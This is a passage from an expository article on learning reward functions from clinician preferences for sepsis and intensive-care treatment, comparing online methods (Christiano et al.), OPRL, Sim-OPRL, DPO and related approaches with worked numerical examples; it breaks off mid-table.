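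1. The policy acts in the environment, produces new trajectories and learns to increase the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips from these trajectories, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The program refits the reward to all the answers so far, and the policy continues training on the new version.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. On the simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, without a hand-written reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

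"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This reduces the effect of mistakes on obvious pairs. If the clips' predicted returns differ by 10 and the person picks the wrong one, the loss is about 3, compared with about 10 without the assumption, which can distort the learned reward considerably.

One of their experiments tested whether the questions need to continue during training. When the program asked all its questions at the beginning, the reward captured only part of what counted as good play. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on forever. (The answers in this test came from the game's true reward, so human error was not to blame.)

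### What live interaction supplies

Acting in the environment supplies new trajectories close to what the current policy would do. These are needed because the reward function has to be accurate in the situations the policy reaches, and those situations change as the policy improves. The early Pong clips came from poor players and contained no endless rallies, so no one had the chance to reject that behavior.

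The same failure could occur in a hospital. A reward function learned from comparisons between ordinary stays might favor steady vital signs, and a policy trained on it might then keep patients deeply sedated on a ventilator for weeks because that keeps their vital signs steady. An online program would soon show this treatment to a clinician, who would reject it, but a program limited to old charts may have no similar case to show.

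Interaction also supplies knowledge of how treatments change a patient's state. A reward function can identify a good clinical course without showing how to bring it about. *SP3O* (2026) notes that many methods before 2017 relied on restrictive assumptions, such as a known transition function. Christiano and colleagues' policies learned by trial and error instead. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* splits the error into one term that shrinks with more recorded transitions and another that shrinks with more comparisons. Asking clinicians for more comparisons therefore can't make up for not knowing what a drug does.

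The online loop cannot be run on patients because it starts with a random policy and discovers errors in the reward by letting the policy exploit them. This is harmless in Pong, but in intensive care a patient would be harmed before the clinician had a chance to object. Most of the policy's decisions would also go unsupervised. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, participants gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with the environment. This was an advantage there because it saved human time, but at that rate clinicians would review less than 1% of the treatment patients received.

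### Comparisons instead of good examples

Preference learning can get useful information from comparisons even when all the care was poor. Suppose two patients needed a vasopressor immediately, but one waited two hours for it and the other six. A clinician who prefers the first course provides evidence that less delay is better, and the resulting reward may favour giving the drug immediately, although neither doctor did. IRL would tend to infer from the same two charts that the doctors had a reason to wait.

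Preference learning needs someone who can compare treatment courses. Judging a two-second video of a robot is easy, but comparing two sepsis stays is harder. A stay of 20 steps with 47 features each contains 940 numbers, and the two patients may differ in age, infection and condition on arrival.

Shorter excerpts are quicker to read, but they leave out context. Christiano and colleagues found that their program learned more per clip but less per frame when the clips were longer, and they suspect that confusing short clips contributed to its failure in the game Qbert. In a hospital, four hours of falling blood pressure could be a crisis or the expected effect of a sedative, and the excerpt may not show which.

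The formula above also assumes that clinicians compare how well the patients did, but they may be judging something else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider people who judge by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best available. Suppose one patient arrives close to death, and excellent care achieves the best possible return of −8. Another arrives with a mild infection and could have had a return of 0, but mistakes reduce it to −3.

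| What the clinician compares | Difference | Preferred course | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 5 | Mild infection, poor care | 99% |
| Regret | 3 | Near death, excellent care | 95% |

Knox and colleagues argue that people usually consider where a segment started, where it ended and how much luck was involved. If clinicians judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by return, the program learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage* instead of a reward. A treatment's optimal advantage is 0 if the treatment is the best available and negative otherwise. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which may explain why the usual method often works despite the wrong assumption. But the advantage already includes the expected effects of current treatments, so it may be misleading when a better drug becomes available.

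The wording of the question therefore matters. Clinicians asked which patient did better are comparing returns, while those asked which patient was treated better are judging something closer to regret. Pairing patients who arrived in a similar condition would make the two questions more alike, but they would still differ because outcomes depend partly on luck.

### What the answers leave undetermined

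In theory, comparisons can reveal more about the reward than treatment decisions can. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons between segments of any length determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of noise. Even unlimited data on treatment decisions cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping, and comparisons limited to complete trajectories can distinguish between only some of them.

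Clinicians' preferences could help distinguish the two vasopressor rewards from earlier, which fitted the same treatment records. Suppose clinicians compare an hour of low blood pressure with the drug to one without it. Under the first reward, the treated hour is worth 0.57 more, so 64% of clinicians should prefer it. Under the second, it is worth 0.51 less, so only 38% should.

But clinicians would have to ignore everything that happens after that hour, even though a vasopressor is given for its later effects. If they consider those effects, they are comparing Q-values. The Q-values differ by 1.39 under both rewards, so both predict that 80% prefer treatment. The comparison would then add no information to the treatment records.

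Additive constants are a more ordinary problem. In the NEWS2 example, the constant determined whether a survivor scored higher than a patient who died early, but comparing clips of the same length can't identify it. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes, but hospital stays vary in length because patients are discharged or die at different times.

Knox and colleagues instead add steps after the end of episodes, with the reward fixed at 0. The comparisons then help to establish whether continuing is better or worse than stopping. They warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending often remains. In a hospital, this bias could lead to a policy that keeps patients too long or treats an early death as a good result.

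Noise in clinicians' answers is as hard to distinguish from the scale of the reward as noise in their treatment decisions. This doesn't affect the best policy unless someone adds a fixed penalty, such as the 30 points Festor and colleagues subtracted for hazardous decisions. Pooling answers from careful and careless clinicians causes a similar problem, because a careful clinician's consistency can look like a stronger preference.

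A judge who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who sometimes does. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons give only the order of the returns, not their spacing. If every clinician prefers full recovery to survival on dialysis, and survival on dialysis to death, the program can always reduce its loss by moving the returns further apart. Their final spacing then depends on technical settings such as when training stops.

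The spacing between the values of outcomes can determine which treatment is better. If full recovery is worth 10 and death 0, a risky treatment with a 90% chance of recovery and a 10% chance of death is worth 9 on average. That is better than certain survival on dialysis if dialysis is worth 5, but worse if dialysis is worth 9.5. Clinicians would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that asking clinicians to compare such gambles would supply the missing information, up to the overall scale of the reward and some reward shaping.

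### Which hour deserves the credit

Preference learning has a *credit assignment* problem because the clinician compares whole courses of treatment, but a policy has to choose a treatment at every step. Suppose a patient's six steps add up to a return of 3. Each step may be worth 0.5, or a single well-timed dose may be worth 3 and the rest nothing. Both reward functions predict the clinician's preference equally well, but they lead to very different decisions about the dose.

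*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual method makes it harder to tell which steps made a segment better. That method learns a scoring function from comparisons of whole segments, then uses it to score single steps, which the comparisons never constrained individually. *PAWS* instead trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting every action in a segment $\tau$ by $\exp(A(\tau)/\lambda)$, where $A(\tau)$ is the segment's total learned advantage and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the best segments dominate.

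They tested this with two types of neural network on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. The figures below are average success rates.

| Comparisons | Credit to whole segments | Credit to single steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51–52% | 40–44% |
| 500 | 78% | 63–67% |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't mean the method finds the decisive action. Taranovic and colleagues also checked how well each policy reproduced an expert's ranking of the segments. The rank correlation was 0.22 with whole-segment credit and 0.05 with single-step credit, so even the better method preserved little of the ranking.

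The test data also suited the method because they came from four policies of different skill, so a segment was usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that giving every action the same weight works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. Hospital stays are often mixed, because several doctors treat the same patient and one wrong dose can occur in an otherwise well-managed stay. The method would encourage the policy to copy that dose along with everything else.

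Comparing two courses of treatment that are identical until a single decision would show much more directly how much credit that decision deserves. Records almost never contain such a pair, which is another reason researchers want to generate trajectories.

### When no single reward fits the judgements

Everything so far assumes that the judgements come from a reward function. The Bradley-Terry model puts all courses in one order, so it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Such preferences are called *intransitive*, and sensible people can have them. In this invented case, a clinician compares three patients on three outcomes and prefers whoever did better on two of them.

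| Outcome | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | A | B | C |
| Time on the ventilator | B | C | A |
| Confusion after waking | C | A | B |

Course A beats B on kidney function and confusion, B beats C on kidney function and ventilator time, and C beats A on ventilator time and confusion, so choosing whichever course wins on more outcomes produces a cycle. The same cycle appears if three clinicians each care about only one outcome and the majority decides, even though each clinician is consistent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three clinicians' answers would give all three courses the same return, and so predict a 50% chance that either course in a pair is preferred, although two of the three clinicians agreed on each pair.

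Disagreement among clinicians can make the fitted model misleading even when their preferences don't form a cycle. If 60 clinicians firmly prefer one course and 40 firmly prefer the other, the fitted difference in returns is 0.41. The difference would also be 0.41 if all 100 were nearly indifferent and 60 happened to choose the first course.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, do without a reward. They use a *preference margin* $M(x,y)$, which measures how strongly one state and action is preferred to another, with $M(x,y)=-M(y,x)$. A margin comes from a reward function only if it adds up:

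$$M(x,z)=M(x,y)+M(y,z).$$

Without this condition there may be no highest-scoring policy, so they call a policy optimal if no other policy is preferred to it on average. They prove that an optimal policy always exists in a broad class of finite problems, that it chooses actions using only the current state, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time. In principle, this makes the approach workable for long series of decisions.

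When preferences form a cycle, the optimal policy may have to choose at random. If three treatments led reliably to courses A, B and C, and preferences among those courses formed a cycle, the policy would give each treatment a one-in-three chance. This is reasonable, but a doctor would struggle to explain to a family that the choice of which complication to risk was random. The practical version of the method also collects new trajectories from the current policy in every round, so it still needs interaction even though it doesn't use a reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues tested it on 13 simulated robot tasks.

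The *Borda score* avoids the lottery by scoring each option on its chance of beating a randomly chosen one. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, use it because some option always has the highest score, even when preferences are cyclic, though in the example above all three courses tie. They also study comparisons that change the next state, as trying two drugs on a patient would. In that case, the main term in the unavoidable loss during learning is multiplied by the cube root of the number of steps, or about 2.7 for a 20-step stay.

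A clinician's ranking of outcomes can be consistent and still not fit any reward function. The McGill University lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* gives the example of someone who applies one criterion first and uses a second only to break ties. A doctor following such a rule might consider quality of life only when the chances of survival are equal. No finite reward for survival can express this rule, because a large enough gain in quality of life would outweigh a tiny difference in the chance of survival. In practice, few doctors would follow the rule for a difference of one in a million, so a reward with a very large weight on survival may be close enough.

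Without a reward function, a model also learns less from the same data. With one, every comparison involving a patient's course helps to place that course relative to all the others, whereas an unrestricted model has to learn each pair separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a simple case where a true reward exists and finds that dropping the reward function increases the bound on the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ options. For 100 courses, which form 4,950 pairs, the bound is roughly ten times larger. A hospital with only a few hundred comparisons would probably do better with a single reward, even though it gets some cycles wrong, provided the hospital first checks whether its clinicians disagree about what matters most.

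## Can preference learning work without treating new patients?

Preference learning can work without treating new patients if clinicians compare treatment courses taken from existing records or from a simulation built on those records. The OPRL method uses recorded courses, and Sim-OPRL uses simulated ones. So far, researchers have tested them mainly on simulated robots, mazes and a simple model of sepsis.

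### Asking about recorded patients

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, introduced OPRL, which is short for offline preference-based reward learning. With hospital records, it would work like this:

1. Train several reward models, which at first differ only because they start from different random values.
2. Draw many random pairs of excerpts from the records.
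3. Have each model predict which excerpt the clinician will prefer, and choose the pair on which the models disagree most.
4. Ask the clinician, retrain the models on all the answers so far, and return to step 2.
5. When the clinician's time runs out, train a policy on the learned reward with an offline reinforcement learning method.

The simplest version asks about random pairs and skips step 3.

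If a share $p$ of the models predicts that the first excerpt will win, their disagreement is $p(1-p)$. With five models, a three-to-two split scores 0.24, a four-to-one split scores 0.16, and full agreement scores 0.

This measure ignores how confident the models are. Suppose two of four models give the first excerpt a 90% chance of winning and the other two give it 10%. For another pair of excerpts, the chances are 51% and 49%. Both pairs score 0.25, but only an answer about the first pair would do much to show which models are right. *Information gain* takes this into account:

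$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance predicted by model $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all $K$ models. The gain is 0.37 for the first pair and 0.0002 for the second. But Shin and colleagues got their best results from simple disagreement among separately trained models. A small group of models may estimate confidence too poorly for the more refined measure to help.

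The records don't need to contain a complete example of good behaviour. In one test, they contained only a simulated robot's trips between random points in a maze. From these trips and a person's comparisons, a policy learned to join pieces of different trips and circle the maze counter-clockwise indefinitely, which the robot had never done in the data. In a hospital, one doctor may start vasopressors promptly but withdraw them slowly, while another starts late but withdraws promptly. A policy could combine the prompt start with the prompt withdrawal. This is safe only if the recorded state includes everything that affects how patients respond to withdrawal, such as earlier doses.

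Shin and colleagues also found a problem with the usual tests of offline learning. When they replaced every reward in the data with zero or another constant, many policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and some did better. The quality of the recorded behaviour mattered much more than the reward. Something similar may have happened in the ventilator study, where equal weights matched clinicians' decisions almost as well as the learned ones. A hospital study of reward learning should therefore include a constant reward as a baseline.

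OPRL can also waste questions on treatments that no sensible policy would give. For example, the reward models may give very different predictions of which of two massive overdoses was worse. The clinician's answer would improve the reward function without helping to choose a treatment.

### Asking about simulated patients

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, presents Sim-OPRL as an alternative. It asks only about policies that might turn out to be the best:

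1. Train five transition models, each on a different random sample of the records. Where they disagree, the effect of a treatment is uncertain.
2. Train five reward models on the clinician's answers so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy that would be best if that model were right. This step uses the learned transition model and subtracts a penalty for treatments with uncertain effects.
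4. Simulate ten patients under each of the five policies. Choose two simulated stays, from different policies, on which the reward models disagree most.
5. Ask the clinician which stay is better, and return to step 2.
6. After the last answer, train a final policy, with penalties for both uncertain effects and uncertain rewards.

Suppose early vasopressors score higher under three reward models, and giving more fluid first scores higher under two others. The program simulates a patient under each plan, and the clinician chooses the simulation they prefer, which makes one group of models less credible. If all five models eventually lead to the same policy, their remaining differences don't affect treatment.

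In a toy problem with five states, simulation reduced the number of comparisons needed from about 30 with OPRL to about 4 with Sim-OPRL. Every recorded trajectory passed through the same bad state, so OPRL never had a pair in which only one trajectory included that state, and it learned slowly how bad the state was. Sim-OPRL could simulate a trajectory that avoided the state, for comparison with one that passed through it. The same difficulty would arise in an intensive-care unit that sedated every patient too deeply on the first day, because its records would contain no stay without deep sedation for a clinician to judge.

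Pace and colleagues mention another practical advantage, which is that clinicians don't have to see real patients' charts. This could make approval easier where hospitals restrict access to data. However, a transition model that has memorised unusual cases might reproduce parts of a real patient's stay, so hospitals would still need to check for this.

### Optimism about rewards, pessimism about treatments

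Sim-OPRL asks clinicians about simulated treatments whose reward is uncertain, but avoids those whose effects are uncertain, because clinicians' answers cannot reduce uncertainty about effects. If very few patients in the records received a treatment, a simulation of it is likely to be wrong. The final policy would have to avoid that treatment anyway, so asking about it would waste the clinician's time.

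Sim-OPRL is optimistic about rewards because it considers every policy that would be best under at least one plausible reward, then requests the most informative comparison between two of them. It is pessimistic about transitions because it assumes a treatment with uncertain effects will turn out badly.

Once the questions are over, optimism about the reward has no further use, because nobody will correct a mistake before the policy acts on it. The final policy is therefore pessimistic about both. It maximises the total of

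$$\bar r(s,a)-w_T\,d_T(s,a)-w_R\,d_R(s,a),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the five reward models, $d_R$ is the largest disagreement among them, and $d_T$ is the largest disagreement among the transition models, converted into units of reward. The weights $w_R$ and $w_T$ set how cautious the policy is.

Pace and colleagues tested these choices by removing them one at a time in the toy problem, where the records did not show how to reach one of the states. Performance fell when the final policy was not pessimistic and when the simulated trajectories shown for comparison ignored uncertainty about transitions. Ignoring that uncertainty is roughly equivalent to using an online method with a learned environment in place of the real one. The method was also less effective when it chose any two candidate policies instead of the two that disagreed most. The researchers did not repeat these tests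 in the sepsis simulator, so it is unclear how much each choice matters there.

Pessimism can also lead to worse treatment. In a medical version of the paper's example, treatment A cures 80% of patients and treatment B cures 40%. A poor transition model estimates 50% for both, with an uncertainty of 40 percentage points for A and 10 for B. The worst-case estimates are therefore 10% for A and 40% for B, so a pessimistic policy chooses B and cures half as many patients as it would with A.

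The choice of $w_T$ can change the policy's decision even when the estimates are right. Suppose the model correctly estimates 80% and 40% but is just as uncertain as before. With $w_T=1$, A scores 40 and B scores 30, so the policy chooses A. With $w_T=2$, A scores 0 and B scores 20, so it chooses B. Pace and colleagues note that the data do not determine these settings and that users must choose them. In a simulator, a researcher can try several values and see which works best, but a hospital can't do this without treating patients.

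### How many comparisons a sepsis simulator required

Pace and colleagues compared the two designs with an online method called preference-based optimistic planning (PbOP). Other researchers had proposed it in 2022 as a theoretical algorithm, and Pace and colleagues wrote a practical version. PbOP runs its policies in the real environment, collects preferences between the resulting trajectories, and uses the trajectories to improve its transition model. It adds a bonus for treatments with uncertain effects, whereas Sim-OPRL subtracts a penalty. In a hospital, the bonus would mean giving patients a treatment partly because its effects are uncertain.

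The table shows the average number of comparisons each method needed, over six runs, to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Problem | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, pairs with most disagreement | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem with five states | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze with four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
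| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | Apparently not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the sepsis simulator, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many comparisons as OPRL, and PbOP needed about a third as many as Sim-OPRL. But PbOP's 75 comparisons require treating at least 150 new patients. The actual number is higher because PbOP requires treating ten patients under each candidate policy before it selects which two to show.

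A program, not a clinician, answered every question using the simulator's own reward, which is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. Under this reward, two survivors have the same return, so comparing them provides no information. A clinician could often say which survivor had the better course, and so might provide more information per question. But clinicians make mistakes, disagree with one another and judge things other than the outcome. This makes 225 a poor estimate of how many comparisons a hospital would need.

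The simulated patients are also much simpler than real ones. The simulator combines heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, blood glucose, diabetes and the current treatments into 1,440 possible states. The three treatments, antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, are each either on or off. Their effects occur with fixed probabilities. For example, starting antibiotics gives a high heart rate a 50% chance of returning to normal. A patient dies when at least three vital signs are abnormal.

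The records were also unusually good. Pace and colleagues generated 10,000 stays with a nearly optimal policy that made some random choices, so a transition model had plenty of data about good treatment and a little about the alternatives. Real sepsis datasets contain about as many stays, but they have dozens of features and many gaps.

The comparison may slightly favour Sim-OPRL because, to save computing time, OPRL chose each question from only 45 of the roughly 50 million pairs that 10,000 stays can form. Sim-OPRL's five policies, with ten simulated patients each, can produce up to 1,000 pairs from different policies. A wider search might have reduced OPRL's 642, but probably not enough to change the ranking, since better questions were only part of Sim-OPRL's advantage. The paper also describes collecting answers in the sepsis simulator in batches of 100. Six runs using whole batches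 could not average 75, so the figures may be interpolated or the description may be out of date.

### Patients who could not exist

A transition model for real patients could produce patients who cannot exist. If it predicts each measurement separately, it may give a patient a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one. It may also produce a patient with failing kidneys and no dialysis whose creatinine returns to normal within four hours. Pace and colleagues' experiment could not show how serious this problem is, because their program could score any sequence of states, however implausible. A clinician asked to compare two such patients might guess, refuse to answer or stop trusting the system.

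The risk grows with the length of the simulation. Suppose each simulated step has a 2% chance of being implausible. A 20-step stay then has a 67% chance of being plausible throughout, and a pair of such stays has a 45% chance. For a pair of five-step excerpts, the chance is 82%. The 2% is only illustrative, and current models may well be worse. *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (2025), an ETH Zurich doctoral thesis that includes work on simulated trajectories of this kind, notes that deep learning still performs poorly on clinical time series because the measurements vary so much in type and frequency.

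A simulated patient who looks plausible but responds wrongly to treatment is harder to detect. Suppose the transition model exaggerates the benefit of large fluid doses, and a simulated patient receives one and recovers quickly. Nothing in the chart looks impossible. If the clinician judges only how the patient did, the answer is still useful, because a quick recovery is good however unlikely it was. The exaggerated benefit can still make the final policy worse, but it doesn't distort the learned reward.

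The answer is misleading if the clinician judges the quality of the decisions. A clinician may reject the simulated stay because so much fluid is usually dangerous, even though this patient recovered. The program treats the answer as a comparison of returns, so it has to lower the reward for something in that stay. It might penalise the fluid, but it might also penalise the normal vital signs that followed. Showing clinicians the patient's condition without the treatment would reduce this problem, but the program would then learn nothing about the burden of treatment.

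Hospitals could reduce simulation errors by starting each simulation from a real patient's recorded state and running it for only a few steps. They could also build the simulator from similar patients' records, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did, so that every state comes from a real person. The sequence of states could still be wrong, for instance if the patient's diabetes disappeared when the simulation moved from one person's records to another's.

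Letting clinicians mark a course as impossible would also help. Researchers could exclude pairs containing such a course when training the reward and use them to find faults in the transition model. The share of rejected pairs would also be useful to report, especially if clinicians judged a mix of real and simulated stays without knowing which were which. If they rejected 5% of real stays and 40% of simulated ones, the simulator would not be ready for Sim-OPRL. OPRL would then be safer because it shows clinicians real stays, even if it needs more questions.

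### Combining comparisons with treatment decisions

Learning from comparisons should also use the records hospitals already have of what clinicians did. Records and comparisons can rule out different rewards. In the earlier single-decision example, recovery is worth 10 points, taking the drug subtracts $c$ points, and treatment raises the recovery rate from 40% to 70%. If a doctor who always treats is right to do so, $c$ is at most 3. But $c$ could still be negative, which would make taking the drug a benefit in itself.

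One comparison rules that out. If clinicians prefer a patient who recovered without the drug to one who recovered with it, then $10 > 10-c$, so $c$ must be positive. Together, the decision and the comparison put $c$ between 0 and 3.

If the records contain no untreated patients, the recovery rate without the drug is unknown, and only costs of −3 or less are certain to explain the doctor's decisions. Clinicians prefer recovery without the drug, which rules out all of these costs. No reward is therefore certain to fit both the records and the preferences, though costs between 0 and 7 remain possible. To narrow this range, researchers would need to learn what happens to untreated patients, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show this.

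In 2024, Kihyun Kim and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, based on linear programming. For a known transition model, a policy is optimal if there are state values $V$ that satisfy

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\;\le\;V(s)$$

for every state and treatment, with the two sides equal for the treatments that the policy uses. If $r$ and $V$ are the unknowns, these conditions are linear. A comparison is linear too, because it requires the sum of rewards along the preferred trajectory to be at least as large as the sum along the other. A standard solver can therefore search for rewards that satisfy everything at once, without trying out a policy or assuming that clinicians follow the Bradley-Terry model.

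However, strict inequalities treat every answer as certain. A single careless answer shifts the reward slightly in the Bradley-Terry model, but with strict inequalities it could exclude the true reward. If clinicians prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by some minimum margin, no reward satisfies all three conditions. Researchers therefore have to allow small violations and decide how large they can be, and how much to trust the recorded decisions when they conflict with the comparisons.

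### Learning without a separate reward model

Sim-OPRL trains reward models, transition models and policies, and an error in any of them can affect the result. Hejna and Sadigh's *inverse preference learning* needs fewer parts. It rearranges the soft Bellman equation from maximum entropy IRL:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Every Q-function therefore implies a reward. If a treatment has a Q-value of 5, the next state has a value of 4 and the discount factor is 0.95, the implied reward is 5 − 0.95 × 4 = 1.2. The program adds up these implied rewards along each recorded stay and adjusts the Q-function until the totals predict the clinicians' preferences. The Q-function ranks the treatments in each state, so the policy follows from it almost directly.

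The method needs no transition model if it uses the recorded next state instead of averaging over all possible next states. This adds noise because patients respond differently to the same treatment. If another patient given the same treatment reaches a state worth only 2, this worse outcome raises the implied reward to 3.1. Such errors tend to cancel out over many patients, but they may not in a few hundred comparisons. Like IRL methods based on the same equation, this one must also avoid overestimating treatments missing from the records.

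With few comparisons, many Q-functions predict the clinicians' answers equally well. Inverse preference learning therefore favours those that imply small rewards, an assumption made for convenience rather than for medical reasons. Pace and colleagues classify the method as offline and practical but lacking robustness guarantees. It also doesn't select which comparisons to show clinicians, so saving their time would require combining it with a method that does, such as OPRL.

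Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers use to train language models, also needs no Q-function. It makes the choices in preferred examples more probable, and those in rejected examples less probable, relative to a reference policy. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-Based RL*, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) analysed how the results of DPO and related methods depend on the loss function, the reference policy and how the examples were collected. Their small experiment used text summaries.

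DPO probably would not work as well on treatment records as it does on text. A patient's next state depends partly on chance, whereas a language model's next state is always the text so far plus the word it chose. A patient may recover despite receiving the wrong drug, and if a clinician then prefers that hospital stay, DPO would make the wrong drug more likely. DPO also produces a policy without a readable statement of what counts as good care, so a doctor could not check the goal separately from the treatment it leads to.

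*Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu et al., 2026) uses a contrastive method to reduce the overestimation that often affects offline learning. The method did much better than earlier ones on benchmarks with sparse rewards. Survival after a long hospital stay is also a sparse reward, so the method may be worth trying on medical records.

Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, start with offline preferences and then add online exploration. They prove limits on how far the final policy is expected to fall short of the best one, and their method outperformed existing ones in simulations and image generation. The exploration makes the method unsuitable for treating septic shock, though it might suit phone messages that encourage exercise, where trying a less effective message does little harm.

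## Where can clinical preferences come from in sufficient number?

In the sepsis simulator, Sim-OPRL needed 225 comparisons, and a program answered all of them. A clinician spending five minutes on each would need almost 19 hours, and real patients would probably require many more comparisons than simulated ones. Researchers have therefore tried to ask fewer questions, or to use preferences that clinicians and patients have already expressed.

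| Source | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Which of two results a clinician prefers | Clinicians' time | A few clinicians' views stand for everyone's |
| Discharge summaries | How a finished hospital stay looks afterwards | Very little, if summaries exist | Good luck and mild illness look like good care |
| Rejected AI recommendations | Which treatment a clinician would rather give | An AI system already in use with patients | Inexperience or lack of time looks like disagreement |
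| Patients' answers | How patients weigh benefits against harms | Repeated questionnaires | The sickest patients can't answer |

### Asking only what could change the treatment

Skipping questions whose answers would not affect treatment can save clinicians' time. Sim-OPRL does this for simulated stays. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) does it for a single choice between two treatments. Its example is Parkinson's disease, where a doctor may start with levodopa or a dopamine agonist. The drugs affect movement, mood, sleep and thinking differently, and no agreed scale combines these effects into one number.

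The method estimates how each drug changes the outcomes from patient records, and learns how to weigh those outcomes from clinicians' comparisons. In each comparison, a clinician sees two sets of symptoms along with the patient's sex, age group and disease duration, and picks the better set. The clinician doesn't see which drug produced which result, so they have to judge the outcome rather than the prescription.

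For patients with characteristics $x$, the method estimates

$$\Psi_x=\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y_1\succ Y_0)\big],$$

where $Y_1$ is the outcome of one such patient on the agonist and $Y_0$ is the outcome of another on levodopa. If $\Psi_x$ is 0.7, clinicians would prefer the agonist patient's outcome 70% of the time, so the method recommends the agonist. A wrong recommendation counts as a loss of $|2\Psi_x-1|$. It is 0.8 when $\Psi_x$ is 0.9 but only 0.1 when $\Psi_x$ is 0.55.

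As in the Bradley-Terry model, clinicians' choices depend on a hidden value for each outcome. The program keeps a range of plausible value functions. Before each question, it calculates how much the answer to each candidate comparison is expected to reduce uncertainty about $\Psi_x$, averaged over the patients awaiting treatment. It then presents the comparison with the largest expected reduction.

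Suppose the two drugs have the same effect on sleep and mood, but the agonist reduces tremor more and impairs thinking. How clinicians weigh sleep against mood may be unknown, but learning it could hardly change the choice of drug. A method designed to learn all their values would still include questions about it, whereas the targeted method would use questions about tremor and thinking.

Giordani and colleagues tested this on 2,000 partly synthetic patients based on a real Parkinson's cohort, with 13 outcomes and follow-up of one to seven years. The program could choose from 1.37 million pairs of real patients' outcomes. The clinician was simulated, with known values that varied with the patient's age and sex. In the main tests, they made the agonist improve tremor and worsen thinking, either mildly or strongly. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in $\Psi_x$ in percentage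 points.

| How the program chose its questions | Mild effect, 80 questions | Mild effect, 150 questions | Strong effect, 80 questions | Strong effect, 150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.3 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| To learn the clinician's values in general | 9.3 | 4.1 | 13.5 | 5.8 |
| To predict the preferred outcome in each treated pair | 7.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| To learn which drug is better | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

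Targeting helps most when few questions can be asked. After 80 questions about the mild effect, its average loss from wrong recommendations was about a third of the next best method's, but by 150 questions the two methods' errors were close. When the drugs had nearly identical effects, targeting did no better than the other two non-random methods, though the choice of drug hardly matters in that case.

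The test covered one choice between two drugs, not a series of choices that affect one another. To extend the method to sepsis, researchers would have to compare whole stays under many candidate policies. This requires a transition model, which brings back the problem of unrealistic simulated patients. The test also treated the estimated drug effects as correct and modelled a single average clinician.

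Targeted questions leave gaps as well. If a new drug improved sleep, the program would have little information about how much that matters and would have to ask again. Giordani and colleagues also warn that the learned values may be less accurate for patient types that are rare in the target population.

### Turning discharge summaries into preferences

When a patient leaves hospital or dies there, a doctor writes a summary of what happened. Tan and colleagues use these summaries as a source of preferences in a method called CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards). They started with 30,594 stays of patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV and kept 25,370 after processing the data. The method has four steps:

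1. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each summary and scores the stay from 1 to 5. It also rates from 0 to 1 how much the summary reveals about the treatment of sepsis.
2. The program pairs stays with different scores and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. A neural network learns a reward for each four-hour step from 48 measurements and the doses of fluid and vasopressor, so that preferred stays have higher returns.
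4. An offline reinforcement learning method trains a policy on this reward.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, perhaps avoidably |
| 2 | Died after a long or expected decline |
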